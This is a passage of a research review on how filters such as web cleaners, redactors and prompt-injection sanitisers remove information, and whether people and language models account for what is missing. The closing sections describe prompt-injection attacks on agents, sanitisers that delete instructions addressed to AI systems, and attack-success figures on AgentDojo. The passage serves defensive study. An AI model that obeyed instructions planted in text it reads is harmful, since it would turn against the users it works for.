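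On average across all the tasks, $\chi$ was 0.4 to 0.6 higher than in the control group. Only about half of the participants answered consistently enough to have a clear type, but 87% of those either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. Jin and colleagues also estimated that most of their receivers were close to one extreme or the other. A filter designed for the average reader would therefore suit very few actual readers.

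Enke then tested whether people fail because the correction is difficult or because they don't think of the hidden numbers, and the evidence favours the second explanation. Nearly 80% of participants gave the right answer when asked directly for the average of numbers drawn only from one side of 100. In another version, the computer chose at random which four of eight numbers to show, so there was no bias to correct. Participants only had to remember that the hidden numbers averaged 100 in expectation, but they neglected them about as much as before.

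Making the visible numbers harder to add up, without changing how hard it was to infer the hidden ones, increased $\chi$ by 0.2 to 0.3. An agent busy with a demanding page may therefore be the least likely to think about what is missing from it. A one-line hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers reduced the average $\chi$ from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median from 0.5 to 0.1.

Unlike the receivers in the game with withheld numbers, Enke's participants didn't improve with feedback. But they had only six practice tasks, and afterwards they learned the true average but not the hidden numbers, so an overestimate could look like bad luck. An agent in ordinary use often gets even less feedback. It may learn that a package it installed was malicious, but not that a cleaner had deleted the warning.

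People also make this error when they learn from one another's outcomes. In an investment game, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect, which was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. This makes sense if people see results only from investments that somebody chose to make, because skilled investors avoid the bad ones and so leave a more favorable record.

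### Vague statements

A filter that shortens text can replace a detail with a vaguer statement. It might change "passed six of ten tests" to "passed most tests", which is true but leaves the reader to estimate how many were passed.

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) studied this with 158 participants in Munich. Senders held a number from 0 to 5 and wanted receivers to guess high. One group could report the number exactly or stay silent, and the other could also name any range that contained it. In the second group, senders holding a 2 or more most often named the range from their own number up to 5, such as "2 to 5" for a 2. A sophisticated receiver takes "2 to 5" to mean 2, because a sender with a higher number would have named a higher range, while a naive receiver guesses the midpoint, 3.5.

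The guesses did cluster at the bottom and the middle of the range. After a vague message or silence, receivers guessed on average a quarter of the way up the range, while the true numbers averaged only 13% of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classified 43% of receivers as naive.

When vague messages were forbidden, senders disclosed something in 52% of cases instead of 75%, but what they disclosed was exact. The naive receivers' average mistake fell by about a quarter of a point, and the sophisticated receivers' mistakes didn't change measurably. For all receivers together, the improvement was distinguishable from chance only when the analysis left out senders who had acted against their own interests. With feedback after each of the 15 rounds, receivers in both groups became more suspicious, but they were still guessing too high at the end.

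As with a missing audit, the right inference depends on who left the detail out. If a seller chose the words "passed most of its ten tests", the reader should suspect only six passes. If a neutral program uses that phrase for every result from six to ten passes, and those results are equally common, eight is a fair estimate.

### Guessing the deleted item from a proxy

An agent that knows something is missing may guess it from a proxy, a visible feature correlated with the hidden one. Bayes' rule requires the agent to use everything it can see, including proxies, but the agent goes wrong when it overestimates the correlation.

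In a hypothetical registry, 20% of established authors' packages and 40% of new authors' packages are unsafe. A filter deletes all the warnings. A naive agent believes that every package is safe. An agent with accurate figures believes that a new author's package is safe with probability 0.6, and installs it. An agent that thinks 60% of new authors' packages are unsafe declines them all, though most are safe. A reminder that warnings are missing, like Enke's hint, wouldn't help this last agent, because it already knows that. It needs the correct percentage or the warnings themselves.

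Something similar can happen to job applicants. To help people with criminal records get interviews, many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about those records on application forms. Because the answer is missing for everybody, its absence reveals nothing about an individual applicant, but the employer can still see or guess the applicant's race.

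For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications in the names of fictitious young men before and after ban-the-box laws took effect in New Jersey and New York City. They randomly varied the applicants' race and criminal record. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the laws took effect. After those employers removed the question, white applicants received 43% more. Agan and Starr think employers relied on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ between the groups.

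Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”*, point out that in that experiment black applicants with a record did better than before, while those without one did worse. White applicants with a record gained the most, because employers seemed to assume that no white applicant had one. If that is right, employers made both errors at once, ignoring the missing information for white applicants and filling it in with a stereotype for black ones.

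Studies that use fictitious applicants can't measure who gets hired, so Doleac and Hansen looked at employment. They used the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, from 2004 to 2014, and compared places that adopted the laws at different times. The laws lowered the probability of having a job by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%, among black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. The estimated drop for similar Hispanic men was 2.3 points, with weaker statistical support. Older black men without degrees became more likely to have a job. That pattern fits employers who were trying to avoid recent offenders better than employers who simply disliked black workers.

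Other researchers have disputed the employment result. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of which laws applied where and when. The corrections hardly changed the estimates from the Current Population Survey. But they found no effect in the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should have been able to detect an effect of that size. Differences in who took part in the surveys didn't seem to explain the disagreement. An earlier study by Shoag and Veuger found that employment rose in high-crime neighbourhoods relative to low-crime ones, although Doleac and Hansen object that who lived in those neighbourhoods may have changed.

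The callback result is more secure because Agan and Starr controlled everything the employers saw. The effect on employment is uncertain. Both findings could be right, since a man who loses a callback from one employer may find work with another.

What happens when employers gain information also supports the idea that they use proxies. Doleac and Hansen cite a study by Wozniak in which black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, though many people had expected such tests to hurt black applicants. The tests seem to have let applicants who didn't use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed from their race.

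### When the deleted item explained the rest

If readers misuse a proxy, a filter could delete the proxy as well. The French public employment service tried this by removing names from résumés. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated the programme in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. Firms that volunteered were randomly assigned to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Those that got anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

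Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the firms volunteered, and if they already treated minority candidates well, hiding the names could only take away an advantage. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if every firm had to use anonymous résumés, including those that discriminate. The other is that recruiters judge a weak point in a résumé less harshly when they know that the candidate belongs to a minority, which anonymity prevents.

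Suppose, as an invented example, that a long gap between jobs appears on the résumés of 10% of strong majority candidates and 40% of weak ones. Because of discrimination, it appears on the résumés of 30% of strong minority candidates and 45% of weak ones. A gap multiplies the odds that a candidate is weak by 4 for a majority candidate, but by only 1.5 for a minority candidate. If the two groups are equally able and a fifth of the candidates belong to the minority, a recruiter who can't see names should multiply the odds by about 2.9 for everyone with a gap. Hiding names therefore hurts strong minority candidates with a gap, even though this recruiter knows the filter rule and reasons perfectly. A recruiter who forgets about minority candidates would multiply the odds by 4 and treat them even worse.

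Cleaners can cause the same loss. Suppose a package's page shows "critical failure: all files deleted" under a heading explaining that the output comes from a deliberately broken test version. If the cleaner removes the heading as boilerplate but keeps the output, the agent will probably reject a sound package. Checking only whether warnings survived the cleaning would not catch this error, because the deletion made a harmless line look alarming.

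## Do language models notice what is missing?

To correct for a filter, an agent has to notice that something is missing, consider why, and adjust its conclusion. A model that can do one of these may still fail at the others. For example, it might spot every gap but answer as if the page were complete, or it might discount a salesman's claims but never consider what was cut by a tool that strips boilerplate from web pages. Researchers have tested language models on all three abilities, but have only partly tested the adjustment.

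### Finding deleted lines

The simplest test shows a model a text with and without some of its lines and asks which lines are missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 14 models, using poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes with about a tenth of the lines deleted. It scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few others.

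| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Models found additions much more easily than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code changes. Deletions were also harder to find when there were fewer of them, so models may be especially likely to miss a single sentence filtered out of a long page.

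Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model looks up relevant parts of its input. Each piece of text supplies a "key" that the model can match against, but a deleted line supplies none. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker wherever they had cut something, which made the deletions easier for the models to find. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker showing where to look would help any reader.

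These scores are from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. An agent that can run code could also solve the task exactly by comparing the two texts line by line. But Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model handles omissions well in general. An agent that reads a filtered page doesn't have the original to compare it with.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

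Some clinics use AI "scribes" to draft notes from consultations, and a second model, called a judge, can check each note against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured whether such judges notice a missing fact.

The researchers first needed notes with a known omission. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as the reference, because all 98 they checked differed materially from the transcript. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, had other models audit the list, and repaired the note to match it. Then they deleted one fact and had a panel of models confirm that it was gone. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. In other notes, they deliberately left a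 fragment or second mention of the deleted fact. For comparison, they also made notes with an added or altered fact.

Eight judge designs were tested, differing in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how often it was asked. Each judge rated a flawed note and the same note without the flaw. The judges rated the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

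In practice, a judge sees only one note and has no complete version to compare it with. The design that ordered the notes best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Designs that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged about 40% of the incomplete notes, but also about a third of the complete ones.

Replacing the question "is anything missing?" with many questions about what is present helped. Fox and colleagues built a system that lists the facts in the transcript and then checks the note for each one. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that described the same procedure, run with plenty of room for reasoning, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the recovery to having a list of concrete facts, and the rest to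 requiring a separate verdict on each fact. The single prompt still missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions, and both methods failed when a second mention of the deleted fact remained elsewhere.

The eight designs ran without reasoning, to match the cost limits of real deployments, so the near-chance results probably understate what a current model can do with reasoning. Even with more reasoning, though, omissions may remain harder to detect than other changes. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a model that can't turn its reasoning off, it correctly ordered about 95% of the pairs with additions or alterations, but only 55% and 68% of those with omissions. Human reviewers may not share this asymmetry. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though only a quarter to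 a third of either.

*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar failure when a model judged medical advice. Scoring against a checklist of critical actions identified 551 answers with harmful omissions, but the judge model rated 477 of them as having no harm from omission.

An agent reading a filtered package page is worse off than the clinical judges, which had the transcript. It can still use what it knows about package pages to list the items it expects, such as a licence, a maintainer and a section on known vulnerabilities, and check for each one. This would reveal that a whole section is missing, but not that a cleaner removed one warning from a section that is still there.

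An agent may be no better at noticing changes to its own history. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that models almost never notice silent revisions to a conversation's transcript when they have no guidance to look for them.

### Asking why somebody said it

Once an agent knows that it is seeing only part of the evidence, it helps to ask who chose that part and what they wanted. The nearest experiments concern what speakers say, not what they leave out. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with an ideal listener who considers the speaker's reasons for making a recommendation. In their benchmark the speaker cares about

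$$R = \lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S,$$

where $R_L$ is the listener's payoff, $R_S$ is the speaker's own, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the speaker's benevolence. The speaker tends to say whatever would lead a trusting listener to the action with the highest $R$. The ideal listener knows this and uses Bayes' rule to work back from the recommendation to the quality of the option.

Suppose the listener loses 1 by installing a bad package, and the speaker earns a commission of $b$. The speaker gains by recommending the bad package if $(1-\lambda)b$ is larger than $\lambda$. Any commission above 1 is enough when $\lambda$ is 0.5, but a close friend with $\lambda$ at 0.9 would need a commission above 9. So the listener should consider both the size of the commission and how much the speaker cares about her.

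Models accounted for a source's motives fairly well in simple settings. In a game about counting coloured dots, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates less after another player's deliberate advice than after secretly seeing that player's real answer. In another experiment, models judged recommendations about finance, property and medicine from people who differed in how close they were to the listener and in what they stood to gain. The judgments of models without reasoning had correlations above 0.78 with those of an ideal listener and above 0.9 with those of human participants. Reasoning models matched the ideal listener less well, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.72.

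Wu and colleagues then gave the models 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos and asked how good the products were. The correlation between the models' answers and the ideal listener's fell below 0.2, partly because the models overlooked the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives among the other details. A prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives brought the models substantially closer to the ideal listener, much as a one-line hint reduced selection neglect in Enke's human participants.

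### Spotting the flaw and trusting the source anyway

Two 2026 studies found the same kind of failure in newer models. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a task and an adviser whose aims it didn't know. The task was to find a safe download among websites with real malware, choose the best of several online listings (one of them a real scam), or pick the code change that would fix a security hole.

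Without advice, six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged between 67% and 74% across the three kinds of task. Honest advice raised success by 20 percentage points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. Skill at the tasks didn't reliably protect a model from bad advice. When asked to rate the advised action between −1 and 1, however, the models gave a negative average rating for malicious advice and a positive one for honest advice, so they could often tell that an action was harmful even though they took it.

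Robinson and colleagues then wrote a program that does the missing step for the model. It uses Bayes' rule and the model's ratings to update an estimate of how useful the adviser is. It then compares that estimate with the agent's own ability before letting the agent follow the advice. This helped the agents recover the performance they had without advice, while keeping most of the benefit of honest advisers. The study used only 24 different tasks, so the figures for any one model are rough, but the average drop is too large to be due to chance.

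*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studied sources that give impossible statistics. A model read a workplace chat in which four people gave conflicting estimates, and then had to give its own. In one scenario, a lone dissenter reported a customer retention rate with a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. A correctly calculated interval would be more than fifty times wider.

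When the researchers showed the claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, the six models identified this flaw in at least 95% of cases. In the chat, the models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the figure only 12% to 29% of the time. When they did, they still endorsed the source in 48% to 77% of cases. In one example, three sources put retention at about 82% and the dissenter put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the dissenter's interval suspicious and then estimated retention at 52% to 55%. Across all three scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

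Pradhan and Goley also tried a prompt that named the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that it produced blanket scepticism, because no model became warier of the fabricated figures without also trusting valid ones less. Their results for the larger Claude models are a little more encouraging. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenter, the prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on fabricated figures from 0.67 to 0.28, and on valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. So the prompt did help the model tell them apart, though it also made the model discount some good evidence. A real agent wouldn't have a list of the exact flaws to look for, and the vaguer prompts had less effect.

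A filter's warning may also fail to change what the agent does. The agent could write in its reasoning that a page looks incomplete and still install the package.

### Adjusting the conclusion

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the adjustment itself. It examines when a missing item justifies the answer "no". In one example, the model must say whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, given a list of titles without that phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If the same titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search, or the complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown.

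$S(q)$ is everything the question covers, and $S(E)$ is everything the evidence covers. An item's absence from the evidence justifies answering "no" only if the evidence is complete for $S(E)$ and $S(q) \subseteq S(E)$. Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of examples in which both members of a pair have the same question and visible facts and differ only in coverage. A naive agent would answer "no" to both members of every pair.

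| Model and prompt | Says "no" when the answer is unknown | Says "unknown" when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no guidance | 40.8% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no guidance | 37.2% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B, no guidance | 76.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule and step-by-step reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% |

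Explaining the rule and asking for reasoning helped when the text stated outright whether the record was complete or partial. With this help, models got both members right in about 95% or more of the pairs. When only the type of source implied that the record was partial, they correctly answered "unknown" in 7% to 22% of cases. They still handled complete records well, so their main error was treating partial records as complete. Instructing Qwen to prefer "unknown" when in doubt reduced its unjustified "no" answers but made it say "unknown" far more often when the record was complete.

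All three models are small, and larger ones may do better. The weakness is still a problem for filtered input, because when a cleaner removes text without marking the gap, the result looks like an ordinary page.

Other experiments suggest that models treat partial evidence as if it were complete, though none of them involves a filter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) is about people who use AI without a lawyer and may not know which facts matter. It cites work by Yang and colleagues in which models silently made up values for facts the user had left out and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), giving a model part of the relevant evidence slightly raised its confidence, in much the same pattern as giving it all of the evidence.

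Auctions offer a cleaner example of selection. In some auctions, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a rough estimate of its value. The winner is usually the bidder who overestimated the value most, so a careful bidder bids less to allow for this. According to *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), language models didn't lower their bids enough. In sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays its own bid, winning models lost 2.54 on average against three rivals and 5.55 against six. Nobody hid anything from these bidders, but they didn't fully account for what winning implied about their own estimates. This is similar to reading a filtered document without accounting for what it implies that a sentence got through the filter.

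In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tests something closer to a filter that picks a side. He asked five open-weight models (models anyone can download) yes-or-no questions on 30 controversial topics, with and without a short list of arguments for one side. The list raised the share of questions on which the model took that side from 13% to 60% for gpt-oss-120b and from 10% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. Irrelevant arguments had less effect, so the models were responding to the content. If one can always find a few decent arguments for either side, a one-sided list should hardly move a reader who knows how the arguments were chosen. But the models had no information about that, so the result can't show whether they would have corrected for the selection.

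### From suspicious speakers to silent filters

A model's skill at judging motives may not help it much in handling filters, though there is no direct evidence either way.

 The two problems differ in several ways.

A model can discount a speaker's claims only if it knows about the speaker. Wu and colleagues stated the speaker's incentives in the simple settings, and a YouTube sponsorship at least contains a sales pitch. But a page processed by an agent's own filter usually doesn't mention the filter or give the agent a reason to ask about it, and developers seem to seldom tell the agent that the filter exists.

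Distrust also corrects the wrong error. A listener who suspects a seller gives less weight to what the seller said. But in the package example, every sentence that gets through the filter is true, and the package's author may be honest. The agent's mistake is to treat the lack of a warning as proof of safety, which it could do even while scrutinising every visible claim.

Even an agent that considers the filter can err by assuming that it removes information in order to mislead. A missing audit is a bad sign if the author withheld it, but not if the filter deletes every audit. A model trained to be wary of self-interested speakers might assume the worst in both cases and reject good packages.

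### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to make a language model the receiver in a disclosure game like Jin and colleagues', where the sender can report a number truthfully or stay silent. Two studies come close. In Cheng and colleagues' Old Bailey trials, the models eventually saw all the evidence, so they only had to correct for its order. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied how much ten models knew about one another's values in trades and auctions. More information sometimes made the outcome worse. In auctions, full disclosure lowered the gains that Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum. But the researchers measured trades, not whether an agent drew the right inference from what it couldn't see.

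The package example would make a simple test. A model is told that 30% of packages are safe and that every unsafe package's page originally carried a warning. It then reads a page without a warning and estimates the probability that the package is safe. One group of models gets no information about a filter, another is told only that a filter ran, and a third is told that the filter removes half of the warnings. For the third group, the correct answer is 0.46, and a naive agent would answer 1. A model that answered 0.73 would have made half the necessary correction.

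The experiment would need a control for arithmetic, like the one in Enke's study. The control group could be told that 30 of every 65 pages without a warning belong to safe packages. If models answer correctly with those numbers but not when given the filter rule, they can do the arithmetic but are not accounting for how the filter selected the pages.

The test should also vary whether the author or a cleaner removed the material. The model should have to decide whether to install the package as well as state a probability, because the agents in Robinson and colleagues' study rated bad advice correctly and then followed it.

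## What do redactors, web cleaners and sanitisers remove along with the clutter?

Each of these filters deletes text based on a cue that a program can easily detect, such as a line's length or the presence of a command, and none checks whether the text matters to the agent's decision. The filter biases the agent's beliefs if text with that cue tends to support the same conclusion. Suppose a package's page carries the line "Warning: do not install version 2. See advisory." with a link on the last two words. Depending on its cue, a filter could delete this line for being short, containing a link, giving an order or conflicting with the request of a user who asked for version 2.

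### Web cleaners

The usual web cleaners rely on hand-written rules about what an article looks like. jusText, by Jan Pomikálek, cuts a page into blocks at paragraph breaks, headings and table cells. With its default settings, it then takes these steps:

1. It discards a block if links make up more than 20% of its characters, or if it contains a copyright sign.
2. It discards any remaining block of under 70 characters that contains a link, and leaves other short blocks undecided.
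3. In longer blocks, it counts function words such as "the" and "of", which are common in prose and rare in menus. It discards the block if they make up less than 30% of the words. It keeps the block if they make up at least 32% and the block has more than 200 characters. Anything in between stays undecided.
4. It settles the undecided blocks by their neighbours. A short block stays if it lies between two good blocks and goes if it lies between two bad ones. If it has one neighbour of each kind, it usually goes.

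The link contains 12 of the warning's 48 characters, or 25%, so the warning fails the first step. If the link covered only the word "advisory", the warning would pass that step and fail the next. Without any link, the result would depend on the neighbouring text, and a warning at the top of a page often has the menu on one side.

Readability, the library behind Firefox's reader view, first removes parts of a page whose names, chosen by web designers, contain words such as "banner", "footer" or "sidebar", unless the name also contains a word such as "article". It then gives each remaining paragraph points for its length and its commas, adds those points to the enclosing part of the page, subtracts points for links, and treats the part with the highest score as the article. Readability can therefore remove a retraction notice in a part called "retraction-banner" before scoring starts.

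Trafilatura, by Adrien Barbaresi, searches the places where publishers usually put the article and falls back on versions of the other two tools when the result looks poor. It can also drop passages that have already appeared several times. It extracts the publication date separately from the text, so an agent that receives only the text may not learn when it was published.

All these cues favour long, connected prose. But text that limits or withdraws a claim, such as a disclaimer, correction or "last updated" line, is often short, formulaic and set apart from the article. Retraction banners look even more like clutter when a journal words them all identically. If the cleaner removes such text, an agent that doesn't allow for the loss will trust findings that the journal has withdrawn and treat old advice as current. If the cleaner removes a mark of trust instead, such as a short "verified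 publisher" badge, the agent will trust the page too little.

Newer extractors learn from labelled pages instead. The small language model that Ma and colleagues trained for *AICC* can in principle learn to keep a retraction banner, but only if its training labels mark banners as part of the article. On their benchmark of 7,887 web pages, the model's output scored an F1 of 81.8% against the reference text, compared with 63.6% for Trafilatura. Language models trained on its output also had an average accuracy about one percentage point higher across 13 tests than those trained on Trafilatura's.

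Scores of this kind barely drop when an extractor removes a notice. A ten-word banner is half a percent of a 2,000-word article, so an extractor could delete every banner and still score 99%. No published test seems to measure how often such notices survive cleaning, or how losing them changes an agent's answers. Pages with corrections or retractions would suit such a test, because researchers could ask the agent whether the original claim still stands.

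### Redactors

A redactor deletes text according to the type of information it contains. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, looks for names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the filter reads the text in one pass and scores how well each of 33 labels fits each token. One label means the token should be left alone. The other 32 mark a token as the beginning, inside or end of an item in one of the eight categories, or as the whole item. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St", "Ben" should get the label for the beginning of a name and "Morgan" the label for the end of one.

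A decoding step then picks the highest-scoring consistent sequence of labels, so that every item that begins also ends. Other software replaces each item with a placeholder.

How much an owner should mask depends on what the two kinds of error cost. If an item is private with probability $p$, leaving it in costs $pm$ on average, where $m$ is the cost of a leak. Masking it costs $(1-p)o$, where $o$ is the cost of hiding something harmless. The owner should mask whenever

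$$p > \frac{o}{o+m}$$

*ASIRF* (2026), which presents another redactor, calls a missed item a "severe compliance failure" and a needless mask "mild over-reduction". An owner who considers a leak 19 times as bad as a needless mask should mask anything that is more than 5% likely to be private. The user might set this threshold, $o$, much higher, because a harmless date or number may be what they need.

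Tests of Privacy Filter differ widely on its accuracy. Uppala (*OpenAI Privacy Filter*, 2026) ran it on 32 datasets, and Steele (*Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, 2026) ran it on more than 500 real documents. In the table, precision is the share of masked material that was private, and recall is the share of private material that the filter masked.

| Text | Precision | Recall | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
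| Synthetic personal data in six languages | 94% | 98% | OpenAI |
| Passwords and keys in program code | 75% | 97% | OpenAI |
| Synthetic medical consultations | 32% | 82% | Uppala |
| Financial text in English | 64% | 49% | Uppala |
| Scraped web pages | 77–85% | 10% | Steele |

The 32% makes the over-masking look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that this dataset treats only details about the person asking the question as private, so masking a doctor's name counts as an error. After further training on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, the filter's F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.96, so much of the problem was a different definition of "private". The 10% also calls for some caution, because Steele works for Tonic.ai, which sells a competing redactor. The precision in that row is the range across all four kinds of document tested. Still, a filter can evidently do very well on synthetic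 text and miss most of what it should catch on real pages.

People also disagree about what should be redacted. For *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), researchers labelled 200 documents by hand and asked 85 people to redact some of them. The participants agreed with 89.4% of the redactions the researchers considered mandatory, but with only 47.7% of those that depend on context. An agent that knows only that a redactor removes "private information" therefore doesn't know what rule the redactor follows.

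OpenAI lists several kinds of text that the filter may mask by mistake, including public places and organisations, sample passwords, and hashes, which are long strings of characters that programs compute from files. A package page may publish a hash so users can check that nobody has tampered with the download. If the filter masks the hash as a password, the agent can't make that check. Masking the product launch date in OpenAI's sample e-mail also seems to be a mistake, because the model card reserves the date category for dates that identify a person.

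The filter may also miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so an agent that uses redacted complaints to estimate who tends to complain would get a skewed answer.

### What masking does to answers

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues tested five older models on eleven benchmarks, with and without masking (*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, 2026). Their masker replaced each name, place or amount with a numbered placeholder, so that every "London" in a text became "location 1". Masking lowered scores by a few points on most benchmarks. Scores fell much further when the models had to answer from retrieved documents, with GPT-4o mini dropping from 0.80 to 0.32. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, four of the five models improved. Deußer and colleagues suspect that names trigger false associations memorised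 in training.

The type of placeholder also mattered. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text and 0.70 with numbered placeholders. It scored 0.58 when every city became "[CITY]" and 0.52 when every masked item became the same marker. Part of the drop may be an artefact of scoring, because a program can't turn identical markers back into the original names. But identical markers also make it hard to tell one person from another. In OpenAI's sample e-mail, for example, the sender and the recipient both become "[PRIVATE_PERSON]".

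In one example from the study, a model filled a gap with a guess. The original question gave the euro's price in dollars as 1.36 yesterday and 1.40 today, and the model correctly answered that the euro had risen. With both amounts masked, the question was unanswerable, but the model reasoned that it took "more" dollars to buy a euro today and concluded that the euro had fallen. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymised and might lack context made no consistent difference to its scores on the three benchmarks where this was tried.

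Masking hurts performance when the answer depends on the masked details. In *Tau-Eval* (2025), anonymisation barely affected judgements of whether a film review was positive, but significantly worsened fake news detection and judgements of whether one statement follows from another. *CAPID* (2026) proposes masking only the personal details that are irrelevant to the user's question. For a question about dosage, the filter would keep a patient's age but mask the name. The filter therefore needs the question before it cleans the text, which is impossible for a redactor that processes documents only once, when they enter an archive.

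### Sanitisers that delete instructions

CommandSans labels tokens much as Privacy Filter does, but it flags instructions. Das and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the instructions to AI systems in 4,000 ordinary texts, then trained a small model to predict whether each token belongs to such an instruction. The sanitiser deletes those tokens and passes on the rest. Because the small model can only label instructions, not follow them, it is harder to attack than a chatbot used for the same task.

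The labels depend on whom the text addresses. In a sample e-mail, a request for the human recipient to post an application is kept, but a sentence addressed to the recipient's e-mail assistant is removed. The sanitiser should therefore keep the warning "do not install version 2" if it recognises that the warning is meant for people, though the sentence does not specify its audience. The rule is sure to target honest guidance for agents. Many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents on how to build and test the program, and a package page might include a notice that automated agents must not install the package on a live server. An agent that never sees such a restriction will believe it has more freedom than it does.

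Das and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks, to test a version with extra training on examples of attacks. This version lowered the share of successful attacks from 34.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4o, from 16.0% to 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 5.0% to 0.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 77.3% of the tasks with it and 69.1% without it, while Claude completed 84.5% with it and 88.7% without it. GPT-4o therefore completed eight more tasks and Claude four fewer, so the test shows no clear gain or loss on harmless input. With a detector that stops the agent whenever it suspects an attack, GPT-4o completed only 7.2% of its tasks.

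*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds instructions in a text by prompting a small language model to follow them. The model produces a single token, and the sanitiser measures how much attention the model paid to each part of the text while producing it. If a stretch of text drew more attention than a set threshold, the sanitiser deletes it and repeats the procedure, up to five times. The procedure ignores who wrote an instruction and whether the user would want the agent to follow it, so legitimate instructions are as exposed to deletion as hostile ones.

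This weakness did no visible damage in the tests. On six kinds of task with long documents and no attack, the sanitiser removed less than one token per document on average and left the scores unchanged. On one set of questions that require several documents, an attack lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.24, and sanitising restored it to 0.59. But Geng and colleagues assume that the documents an agent reads generally contain no instructions, and their test material, such as research papers, news and government reports, mostly fits that assumption. An installation guide, which consists largely of instructions, would be a harder test. When the text did contain an attack, about a fifth of what the sanitiser deleted was harmless. The researchers suspect that these deletions are why the code completion score recovered only to 0.37 after sanitising, compared with 0.42 without an attack.

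Some of the rival sanitisers tested in the PISanitizer paper did considerable damage to harmless text. In a task where the model has to find the paragraph that matches a summary, the score fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.33 with DataFilter and 0.27 with PromptLocate. The comparison favours PISanitizer, which was designed for long documents, whereas DataFilter was designed for short ones.

### Sanitisers that delete contradictions and changes

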